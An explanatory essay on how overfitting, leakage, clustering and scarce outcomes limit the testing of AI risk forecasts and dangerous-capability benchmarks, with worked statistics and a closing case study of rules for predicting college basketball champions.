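# Overfitting in small-sample tests of AI risk forecasts and dangerous-capability predictors

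## What is being predicted and how predictions are tested

Overfitting happens when someone fits a rule to chance features of past cases, so that the rule does worse on new ones. It is a danger when there are many possible rules and few cases. Forecasts of harm from AI and measurements used to identify AI models with dangerous abilities are both at risk, because there are many of them and so far few outcomes to check them against.

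In a made-up example, evaluators run ten AI models through a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks). They also use slower, more expensive tests to find out whether each model gives a beginner real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Seven models give no such help and score between 22 and 51. Three do help, and score 64, 70 and 78. A cut-off at 60 sorts all ten correctly, and so does a cut-off at 55. An eleventh model then scores 57, so it is flagged as dangerous only under the lower cut-off. The first ten cases give no reason to prefer either cut-off. Even a score of 30, well below the gap between the two groups, would leave some doubt, because the benchmark may have matched the first ten results by luck.

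### Three objects of prediction

People who talk about predicting AI risk may mean any of three things, and each has its own test of being right.

One kind of prediction is the probability that some AI-related harm occurs by a given date, such as a 5% chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a thousand people before 2030. If the forecaster words the question precisely enough, the outcome is a clear yes or no. For catastrophes, every answer so far has been no. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are also hard to test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, found no resolved AGI forecasts that could be used to grade forecasters. It cites an older analysis of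 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts. Narrower questions, such as whether some model will reach a given test score by December, do resolve, and forecasters have begun to build track records on them.

A *capability predictor* is a measurement or formula, such as the benchmark in the made-up case, that people use to say what a model can do, or will be able to do, before anyone observes it directly. The outcome is what people then observe directly, for instance in a trial where volunteers attempt a task with and without the model. The model's *uplift* is the improvement in their performance at a harmful task. Each model yields one outcome per ability, and a trial costs far more than a benchmark run, so outcomes are much scarcer than scores. Outcomes from related models also provide overlapping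 information. Ten models from three companies share training data and methods, so they may provide only as much information as four unrelated models, which would make the *effective sample size* four.

A *risk indicator* is a measured quantity, such as a test score or an incident rate, that people take as a sign that a harm is becoming more likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that when an indicator reaches a threshold, the company's safeguards must reach a matching standard. Reaching the threshold serves as an alarm, and the alarm is correct if harm would have followed without the precaution. Once the company takes the precaution, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A year without harm is equally consistent with a correct alarm and a needless one, so alarms that people act on can almost never be scored.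 A missed alarm is easier to recognise because the harm occurs. Aviation and other dangerous industries learned from such accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can rely on doing the same, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global.

The same score can play two of these roles. Evaluators may infer from it that a model could help a beginner build a weapon, and the company may restrict the model because it infers from the same score that an attack is likely. The first inference can be right even if the second is wrong, so they have to be tested separately.

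### What hangs on an alarm

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks and typically tie precautions to capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, pairs thresholds with safeguards. For example, if models can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters on the model's use, controls on who may bypass them, and security measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it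 plans to release the model.

A false alarm under such a policy delays work and uses up computing power. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed some of the effects: a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, a hold on the largest planned training run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. A separate security incident involving Hugging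 Face also prompted these steps, but if Astra lacked Critical ability, a good part of the delay and extra computing resulted from a false alarm.

When an alarm is missed, safeguards arrive after the capability they were meant for. It is disputed whether this has happened at Anthropic. The company's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it can meet if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold for automated research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models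 had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against the required 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote it in a personal capacity and without access to the unredacted evidence. Four days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

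Well-informed people therefore could not agree on whether or when the event had happened. This is worse than the made-up case, where the evaluators at least knew which three models were worrying.

### The vocabulary of testing

*In-sample* performance is how well a rule does on the cases used to build it. The ten out of ten above is in-sample if the evaluators chose their cut-off after seeing all ten models. *Out-of-sample* performance is how well the rule does on cases that played no part in building it, such as the eleventh model. An overfitted rule does well in-sample and badly out-of-sample. For example, if one of the seven harmless models had scored 66, an evaluator could have kept the perfect record by adding "unless the company released the model in March" to the rule, which would be a clear case of overfitting.

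The usual protection is a *holdout set*, a group of cases that the builders set aside and use only for testing. For example, they might choose the cut-off using six models and then test it on the other four. This works only once, because if they dislike the result and move the cut-off, they have used those four models to build the predictor too.

Forecasts can be tested on past or future events. A *backtest* applies a method to events whose outcomes are already known. For example, an analyst in 2026 might fit a trend to models released up to 2024 and check how well it would have predicted 2025. In a *live test*, the forecaster records the forecast before the outcome exists, for example by publishing an expected score for the eleventh model while its developers are still training it. Backtests take little time or money, but they are open to *leakage*, in which information about the outcome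 reaches the rule or the forecaster before the test. For example, a language model asked to predict the winner of a 2024 election may have been trained on text that reports the result.

A *base rate* is how often an event occurs in a reference group, before considering the details of a particular case. Three of the ten models helped beginners, so the base rate in that group is 30%. The rate depends on which group is chosen, and it might be far lower among all the models released in the same years. *Distribution shift* is a change in the process that produces the cases, so that past cases no longer represent future ones. If the first ten models could only answer questions and the eleventh can also search the web and run software, a score of 57 may mean something different for the eleventh.

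### Scoring a probability

A cut-off is right or wrong in each case. A probability needs a score, and two are standard. For N forecasts, write p for the probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and o = 0 if it did not. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [o × ln p + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens.

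Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that the eleventh model will help beginners. If it does not, the Brier score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and the log loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If it does, the Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the log loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of about 0.69 in either case.

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, if the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for saying p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p = q. The second does not depend on the forecast, so even a forecaster who always states the true chance gets bad scores on some questions, and a few questions are a poor guide to who is better.

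Brier scores and log loss both have trouble distinguishing between forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, and their log losses are about 0.010 and 0.001, so their scores differ very little despite a tenfold disagreement. If it does happen, log loss separates them (4.6 against 6.9), but the Brier score still barely does (0.980 against 0.998).

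A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can achieve it by knowing only the base rate. If 10 of 100 questions come true, a forecaster who gives every question 10% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A second forecaster gives 40% to 20 of the questions, of which 8 come true, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 come true. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, which lowers the Brier score to 0.0675. The difference of 0.0225 measures what statisticians call *resolution*. A published Brier score therefore means little without the score that the base rate alone would have earned on the same questions.

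### Three ways a good record misleads

A rule may appear to predict outcomes well only because people tried many rules and kept the best one. With ten models and hundreds of benchmarks, a few benchmarks can match the outcomes by luck, and the more benchmarks people try, the better the best one will look. This can happen without dishonesty, for example when twenty teams test one benchmark each and only the team with the striking result writes it up. Safety frameworks also allow some selection of this kind. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is understandable when models change this fast, but it means that people may choose the deciding test after they have seen some results.

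A predictor can also do well on a test because the answers leaked into its training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, a sign that the questions may have been in its training data. Adding test cases reduces the effect of luck but not necessarily that of leakage, since a test with a thousand leaked questions can be as misleading as one with ten.

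The remaining possibility is that the rule was sound but the world changed. According to Cotra's account of METR's findings, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. An analyst who had fitted the earlier trend with a proper holdout set and no leakage would still have forecast too little progress. The questions can also change. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones, such as when AI will match human intelligence in general. A holdout set from the old period cannot reveal either change, because it comes from the same period as the cases used to build the rule. A live test can, but only if the change happens before the forecasts resolve. It also rules out leakage of the result, since no result exists yet, but it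 does not stop anyone from picking out the luckiest of two hundred live forecasters afterwards.

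## What a small sample can and cannot show

When people try many useless benchmarks and keep the best, we can calculate how good it will look by luck alone. The result depends on the number of benchmarks and the number of cases.

### How luck grows with the number of tries

Suppose the evaluators in the made-up example measure uplift on a scale, instead of sorting models into two groups, and calculate each benchmark's correlation with it. If they try 20 useless benchmarks on ten models, they should expect the best one to correlate with uplift at about 0.6. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a useless benchmark has a true correlation of 0, meaning it has no linear relationship with uplift. Its measured correlation across n models varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten models. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average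 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.87 × 0.33 = 0.62. The exact figure is slightly lower because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The table gives the median best correlation for other cases, assuming normally distributed scores and benchmarks that are independent of one another.

| Models | Best of 5 useless benchmarks | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
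| 20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The best correlation grows slowly with the number of benchmarks, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number, and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models. With 20 benchmarks and ten models, it is 0.60. It rises to 0.74 with 100 benchmarks and still ten models, and falls to 0.26 with 20 benchmarks and 50 models.

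Ordinary significance tests do not account for the number of benchmarks tried. With ten models, a correlation beyond 0.63 in either direction passes the usual 5% test, so a useless benchmark passes one time in 20. If 20 useless benchmarks are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The standard remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of tries grows. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this across every pair of models, including pairs that the user might not have reported. For 20 benchmarks and ten models, the simplest such correction raises the threshold from 0.63 to 0.84, which many useful benchmarks would also fail to reach. Real benchmarks overlap, so 20 of them amount to fewer than 20 independent tries. But people also try different prompts, scoring rules and selections of models, and seldom count those tries.

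The same arithmetic applies to the cut-off at 60 that sorted all ten models correctly. There are 120 ways to choose which three of ten models score highest, so a useless benchmark has a 1/120 chance of ranking the three dangerous ones highest. If the evaluators named their benchmark in advance, its perfect record is fairly strong evidence. If they picked it from 20 useless ones, they had a 15% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. With 200, the chance was 81%.

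Combining benchmarks makes it even easier to fit noise. A regression predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of scores plus a constant. With nine benchmarks it has ten adjustable numbers, enough to match any ten outcomes exactly. With fewer benchmarks, the fit still overstates how well they predict. Across n models, p benchmarks unrelated to the outcome account on average for a share p/(n − 1) of its variation, so five of them account for an average of 56% of the variation among ten models.

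An analyst may be suspicious of a model with nine variables and ten cases, but pruning the variables before fitting the model hides the overfitting without removing it. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) describes how the statistician David Freedman demonstrated this in 1983 by using one regression to select variables and then fitting another to the survivors on the same data. If an analyst starts with 50 useless, uncorrelated variables and keeps those that pass a loose test at the 25% level, about 12 survive. These include the two or three of the original 50 that would pass at the 5% level by luck. At least a fifth of the variables in the second regression will therefore look significant, when the test is supposed to let through only one useless variable in 20. A reader who sees only the 12 survivors cannot tell that anything is wrong. According to *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*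 (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009), this commonly happens when there are about as many variables as data points.

### When ten models are fewer than ten cases

So far each model has counted as a separate case. Suppose instead that n models come in clusters of m, perhaps because each developer released m of them, and that results within a cluster correlate at r. The average of m independent results has variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of one result. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

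Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r = 0, every model counts in full, and if r = 1, each developer counts once. If r = 0.8, twelve models, four from each of three developers, count as 12/3.4, or about 3.5 independent models. Adding more models from the same developers barely increases this number, and even 120 would count as only about 3.7.

Developers can make models even more alike by *distilling* them, or training one on another's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Analysts can't always tell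 which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. The most capable models, which matter most for dangerous capabilities, may therefore be the least independent cases.

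Models from the same family do not always make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open-weight models estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Errors by different models correlated at 0.59, with no detectable extra similarity within families. Two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so 30 of them were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

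Some reported correlations between models' forecasting errors are higher than they should be. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concluded that the three were in effect one noisy forecaster. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcomes raise the correlation. If two people assign random, unrelated probabilities to the same questions, 30% of which resolve yes, and each person's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, their errors will correlate at 0.70. Most of Spiro's 0.77 could therefore come from the shared outcomes rather than from similar thinking.

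These studies measure errors on questions, whereas for a capability predictor, r is the correlation between its errors on related models. A dozen outcomes are too few to estimate r well, so analysts have to assume several values and check whether their conclusion holds for each. They can also give each model family its own baseline, as the multilingual test *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) does to avoid overly narrow confidence intervals. Standard corrections for clustering are also less reliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5% test produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

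Clustering also reduces the information in a benchmark with thousands of questions. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule, and answers to questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so the test is only as informative as one with roughly 130 independent questions. Three leading models scored within a point of one another, a difference too small for the test to separate them.

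### How many questions separate two forecasters

Suppose two people forecast the same N questions. On each question, subtract one person's Brier score from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of s/√N. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gap when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that happening, the true gap d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so d = 2.8 × s/√N, and therefore:

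N = (2.8 × s / d)²

With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a true gap of 0.02, the required N is 28², or about 780. That gap is not trivial, since it is close to the 0.0225 difference between the skilled forecaster and the one who knew only the base rate in the earlier example. Halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples the required N to more than 3,100.

With only 100 questions, the better forecaster has a 16% chance of finishing behind, and the test detects the gap only 17% of the time. Any gap it detects is also an overestimate, because the measured gap must exceed 0.039, almost twice the true gap, to be detected. The figure of 780 questions holds only if the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five, and score differences within a group correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the test needs about 1,720 questions.

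Researchers can miscalculate how many questions they need. Spiro also tested whether the launch of ChatGPT had moved human forecasts towards those of language models. With 179 questions, the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured, and Spiro suggested that about 500 would be enough. The correct number is about 1,340, because the measured effect was 0.023, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 0.063, and the number of questions needed grows with the square of the ratio between them.

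US presidential elections provide one outcome every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long a good forecaster would need to pull ahead of a pundit who tosses a coin. They assumed the forecaster is right 75% of the time, as the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight was over four elections. After one election, the forecaster leads with probability 37.5%, trails with probability 12.5% and is otherwise level. The chance of leading reaches 95% only after 24 elections, or 96 years, and a forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections to reach it.

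Comparing two good forecasters can take much longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagined an election, held every four years, that one side always has an 89% chance of winning. A forecaster who always says 89% would need 28 years to reliably get a better Brier score than one who always says 50%, and 2,588 years to reliably beat one who always says 85%.

State results add limited evidence, even though each election has 51 of them, because a polling error in one state often appears in others too. Grimmer and colleagues show that the variance of measured accuracy is σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T, where T is the number of elections, N is the number of contests in each, σ² is the variance for a single contest, and ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's results in the same election. More contests shrink the first term, but only more elections shrink the second. This is the design effect in another form,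 and at ρ = 0.2 the 51 contests would be equivalent to 4.6 independent ones. In a simulation that took FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, it took 56 to 88 years to distinguish that model from four weaker forecasts using state-level Brier scores. These are best-case figures, because the simulated elections never changed in character.

Forecasting tournaments on AI can include hundreds of questions a year, so they may need less time to test forecasters. But many of the answers are correlated because they depend on how fast the same few companies progress, much as state election results depend on the same national campaign.

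### Events that have not happened

For catastrophes, forecasters have only a record of non-events. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p still reasonably compatible with the record, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate above about 3%.

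Eypasch and colleagues restrict the shortcut to more than 30 trials, but the exact formula works for any number. Three years without an AI catastrophe, treated as three trials, are compatible with an annual probability of up to 63%. Hardly anyone believes the probability is that high, but ruling it out requires knowledge beyond those three years.

If there are a few events, an exact interval replaces the rule. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response rated more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The published results do not give the share of such responses among all those that users receive, which is a different quantity. On one of the four prompts, for example, the model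 went wrong in only about half of its sampled responses.

Non-events also do little to settle disagreements. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.4% chance over some period and another gives it 3%. The first therefore gives a 0.996 probability that it won't happen, and the second 0.97. If it doesn't happen, the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the result favours one forecaster over the other, is 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who had considered the two equally likely to be right should now favour the first by 50.7% to 49.3%. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 113 independent non-events of this kind. A single catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by 7.5 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

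*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects that the rule of three ignores what people already know, and that a deliberately cautious upper bound can mislead when used in a later calculation. It recommends starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents existing knowledge, and updating it on the data. But with little data, the prior largely determines the answer. After three quiet years, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, two standard priors meant to express ignorance, give average annual probabilities of 20% and 12.5%. A prior equivalent to one event in 100 trials gives just under 1%, about where it started. Writing down the priors makes the disagreement between the two forecasters explicit, but three quiet years cannot show whose prior is better.

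### Choosing and testing on the same cases

When cases are scarce, setting some aside as a holdout set leaves too few for choosing a rule. *Cross-validation* uses every case for both choosing and testing, but never at the same time. With ten models, the evaluators would choose a cut-off using nine, test it on the tenth, repeat this until each model has been the test case once, and average the results. If they fixed the procedure in advance, the average is a nearly unbiased estimate of how well it performs on new cases of the same kind. If three of the models are close relatives, the evaluators should leave out all three together. Otherwise, the cut-off tested on one of them will have been chosen using the other two.

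The estimate becomes biased when people use it to choose between rules. If five useless rules each have an even chance of looking better than they are, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. The evaluators will then pick the one that looks best. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect on simulated medical data. Each data set had 40 patients in two equal groups and 6,000 gene measurements that were pure noise, so no method could achieve a true error rate below 50%. They tuned one standard method by keeping the setting with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8%, and in 22% of the data sets it was more than 20 percentage points too low.

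Varma and Simon's remedy was nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets one patient aside, an inner loop repeats the whole tuning process on the other 39, and the outer loop then tests the resulting rule on the patient left out. The average estimated error was 54.2%, slightly too high because each rule had one patient fewer to learn from. The outer loop has to repeat every choice, including which genes to use. In AI evaluation, those choices would include which benchmarks to keep, and evaluators may have made them informally over months.

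An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* (Dougherty and Dalton, 2013) describes a test on records from 295 breast cancer patients. Researchers repeatedly drew 50 patients, built a rule to predict prognosis, cross-validated it, and measured its errors on the remaining 245. Over 10,000 repetitions, the cross-validated error was almost unrelated to the error on the remaining patients. Someone with only one sample of 50 could not have told from cross-validation whether their rule was one of the better or worse ones.

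Finance has the same problem on a larger scale, because a computer can backtest millions of trading rules on one price history. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) developed a way to estimate how often the best rule in a backtest does poorly on data not used to choose it. They divide the history into an even number of blocks, use half the blocks to pick the best rule, and rank that rule against all the others on the remaining half. They repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks, which gives 6 splits for 4 blocks and 12,870 for 16. The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of splits in which the chosen rule ranks below the median on the remaining half. Picking a rule at random would give about 50%.

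Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 monthly trading rules on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, which no rule could predict. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its volatility) of 1.27, and by a standard test, the chance that the true ratio was below zero was less than 1%. The probability of backtest overfitting was 55%, so choosing the best rule was no better than choosing one at random. When they added a real monthly pattern to another random series, the best rule's Sharpe ratio was only a little higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

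The method needs a complete list of the rules that people tried, since leaving out the failures makes the result look better. It cannot detect a change that occurs after the data end, and its result becomes meaningless if people search for the rule that scores best on it. A high value can also arise when all the rules are about equally good. Evaluators could apply the method to 20 benchmarks and ten models, because ten models can be split in half in 252 ways, but rankings based on only five models would be very noisy.

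Bailey and colleagues also distrust simple holdout sets. Researchers often know roughly what happened in the period they set aside, and a holdout result doesn't show how many rules they tried. (Other researchers have developed ways to limit the damage from using a holdout set repeatedly.) When the sample is small, the holdout set is also too small to measure accuracy precisely. A predictor that gets four out of four held-out models right could still, at 95% confidence, have a true accuracy as low as 47%.

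### When a few cases are enough

Scientists sometimes learn a lot from very little data. Bailey and colleagues give the example of Newton, who needed no significance test for gravity because the effect was so much larger than the noise. Dougherty and Dalton argue that small samples can also yield knowledge in noisier fields if researchers have enough prior knowledge. They sharply criticize papers that select from 30,000 genes using fewer than 100 patients. They note that, without assumptions about how the data arise, one mathematical guarantee for cross-validation on 200 cases allows a typical error of 0.5 in an estimate that must lie between 0 and 1.

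Researchers can estimate a rule's error rate much more accurately from a small sample if they make assumptions. In a simulation with 30 cases, Dougherty and Dalton's method, which combines the data with a prior, usually estimated the error rate to within about 0.05. Its estimates were typically off by less than half as much as those from cross-validation. But they generated the simulated data from the same prior that the method used, so the simulation shows how much a correct prior helps and doesn't test how badly the method does when the prior is wrong.

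*Shrinkage* is a milder way to use prior knowledge. It pulls each estimate towards a default value, and pulls harder when the data are noisier. For the benchmarks, the natural default is a correlation of zero. Luck alone makes measured correlations vary with a standard deviation of 0.33. If the 20 measured correlations have a standard deviation of 0.39, the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The best estimate for each benchmark is then its measured correlation multiplied by 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.33²), or about 0.26, so the highest measured correlation shrinks from 0.60 to 0.16. This corrects for having picked the highest result, but only if the evaluators kept all 20 results and zero was a sensible default. Lukacs and colleagues studied a related method, which averages over many candidate regressions instead of using only the one that fits best.

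Simple rules also reduce overfitting. A single cut-off has one adjustable number, so it can fit far fewer chance patterns than a regression with nine weights. That advantage disappears if people try 200 benchmarks to find one where a single cut-off works.

A few cases can therefore be enough when researchers use theory to choose the rule before anyone looks at the outcomes, the rule has few adjustable parts, and its predicted effect is large compared with the noise. The theory also needs support that is independent of these cases. A benchmark made up of the steps a beginner would have to carry out has more of this support than a general science exam that happened to rank ten models correctly. Even then, the next case has to come from the same process as the earlier ones.

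## Sports tournament models and their records

Each basketball tournament or football World Cup produces one champion, so anyone looking for the traits of champions has about as few cases as an evaluator looking for the traits of dangerous AI models. But sports fans can test their rules on a new champion every year or every four years.

### The basketball champions' rule

Each March, 68 US college basketball teams play a knockout tournament, and tens of millions of Americans try to predict the results. Many consult KenPom, a website where Ken Pomeroy rates teams by the points they score and concede per 100 possessions, adjusted for opponent quality and game location. According to a popular rule, the champion will be a team that ranks in the top 25 for both offence and defence. The site's tables seem to support this rule. They list Baylor, the 2021 champion, as second in offence and 22nd in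 defence.

John Gasaway, in *Stop worrying about “top 25 in both offense and defense at KenPom”* (2022), pointed out that the ranks used for this rule include the tournament itself. Just before the 2021 tournament, Baylor ranked third in offence and 44th in defence. It then won six games, several against very good offences, and rose 22 places in defence. This is leakage, because champions meet the rule partly as a result of having won. People predicting the tournament had only the earlier ranks, and if they had applied the rule to those, they would have dismissed Baylor. They would also have dismissed North Carolina in 2009 and Duke in 2015, which both ranked 37th in defence before they won.

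From 2002 to 2021, 151 teams, or about eight a year, met the rule by ranking in the top 25 on both offence and defence before the tournament. They included 13 of the 19 champions (there was no tournament in 2020). Gasaway found that the six highest-rated teams overall each year included 16 of the 19 champions among only 114 teams. About 14% of the teams in the top six won the title, compared with 9% of those that met the rule. Overall rating probably does better because it allows a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, Baylor's excellent offence put it fourth overall in spite of its defence.

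But Gasaway also chose the cut-off of six by looking at past champions. Florida in 2006 and Duke in 2015 both won when ranked sixth, so a cut-off of five would have included at most 14 of the 19 champions. The 16 out of 19 is therefore an in-sample result, like the 13 out of 19. The champions since then provide an out-of-sample test, and FOX Sports' *KenPom Trends to Know Before Filling Out Your Men's March Madness Bracket* (2026) gives their pre-tournament ranks.

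| Champion | Offence | Defence | Overall | Top 25 in both? | Top six overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas 2022 | 6 | 29 | 6 | No | Yes |
| UConn 2023 | 6 | 18 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| UConn 2024 | 1 | 11 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Florida 2025 | 1 | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Michigan 2026 | 8 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The top-six rule included all five champions, and the two-part rule included all but Kansas. Before the 2022 tournament, SportsLine (2022) used past trends to argue against most of the favourites, including Kansas, whose defence ranked 29th, but Kansas won. Kansas only just met Gasaway's top-six cut-off, and a top-five rule would have missed it and tied with the two-part rule.

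Both rules did better on the new champions than on the old ones, which gives no sign of overfitting, but five tournaments are too few to be likely to reveal it. If the top-six rule holds for 16 champions in 19 over the long run, it will hold for five in a row 42% of the time. A perfect record over five tournaments is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%. Better reasons to trust the rule are that it has only one adjustable number and that people would expect the best teams to win without looking at past champions.

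Other rules are fitted much more closely to past champions. TeamRankings' *3 Stats That Predict NCAA Tournament Champions Almost Every Year* (2026) uses the site's own ratings and recommends teams that rank 33rd or better in offence, 66th or better in defence and 23rd or better in schedule difficulty. These cutoffs are the exact ranks of three past champions: Louisville in offence in 2013, Kansas in defence in 2022 and UConn in schedule difficulty in 2014. TeamRankings used only pre-tournament ranks, so there is no leakage, but it set the cutoffs to include teams that it already knew had won.

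Fifteen of the 18 champions since 2007 meet all three conditions. If the offence and defence cut-offs were each one place stricter, only 13 would. The schedule cut-off suits the rule's purpose even less, because it was set by the 2014 UConn team, which ranked 89th in offence and fails the rule anyway. TeamRankings also reports a 93% success rate, which it gets by counting the three conditions separately for each champion (50 of 54 were met). A champion that fails one condition still adds two successes to that count, even though the rule would have eliminated it. For someone using the rule, the relevant in-sample success rate is 15 out of 18, or 83%.

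The leak that Gasaway described in 2022 was still present four years later. FanSided's *KenPom stats say these 11 teams can win a national championship* (2026) reported that in almost 30 years no team had won without finishing in the top 40 for offence and the top 25 for defence. Those final ranks included tournament games, but the article applied the same cut-offs to teams that had not yet played the tournament. On pre-tournament ranks, at least four champions since 2009 (North Carolina, Duke, Baylor and Kansas) had a defence outside the top 25, so this apparently perfect rule would have eliminated the eventual winner about once every four years.

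FOX Sports used pre-tournament ranks but chose its cut-offs, 21st for offence and 31st for defence, to fit past champions. Nine teams met both in 2026. FOX also listed past champions' ranks for speed of play, luck and the difficulty of their non-conference games, so readers had plenty of other statistics to build a rule from.

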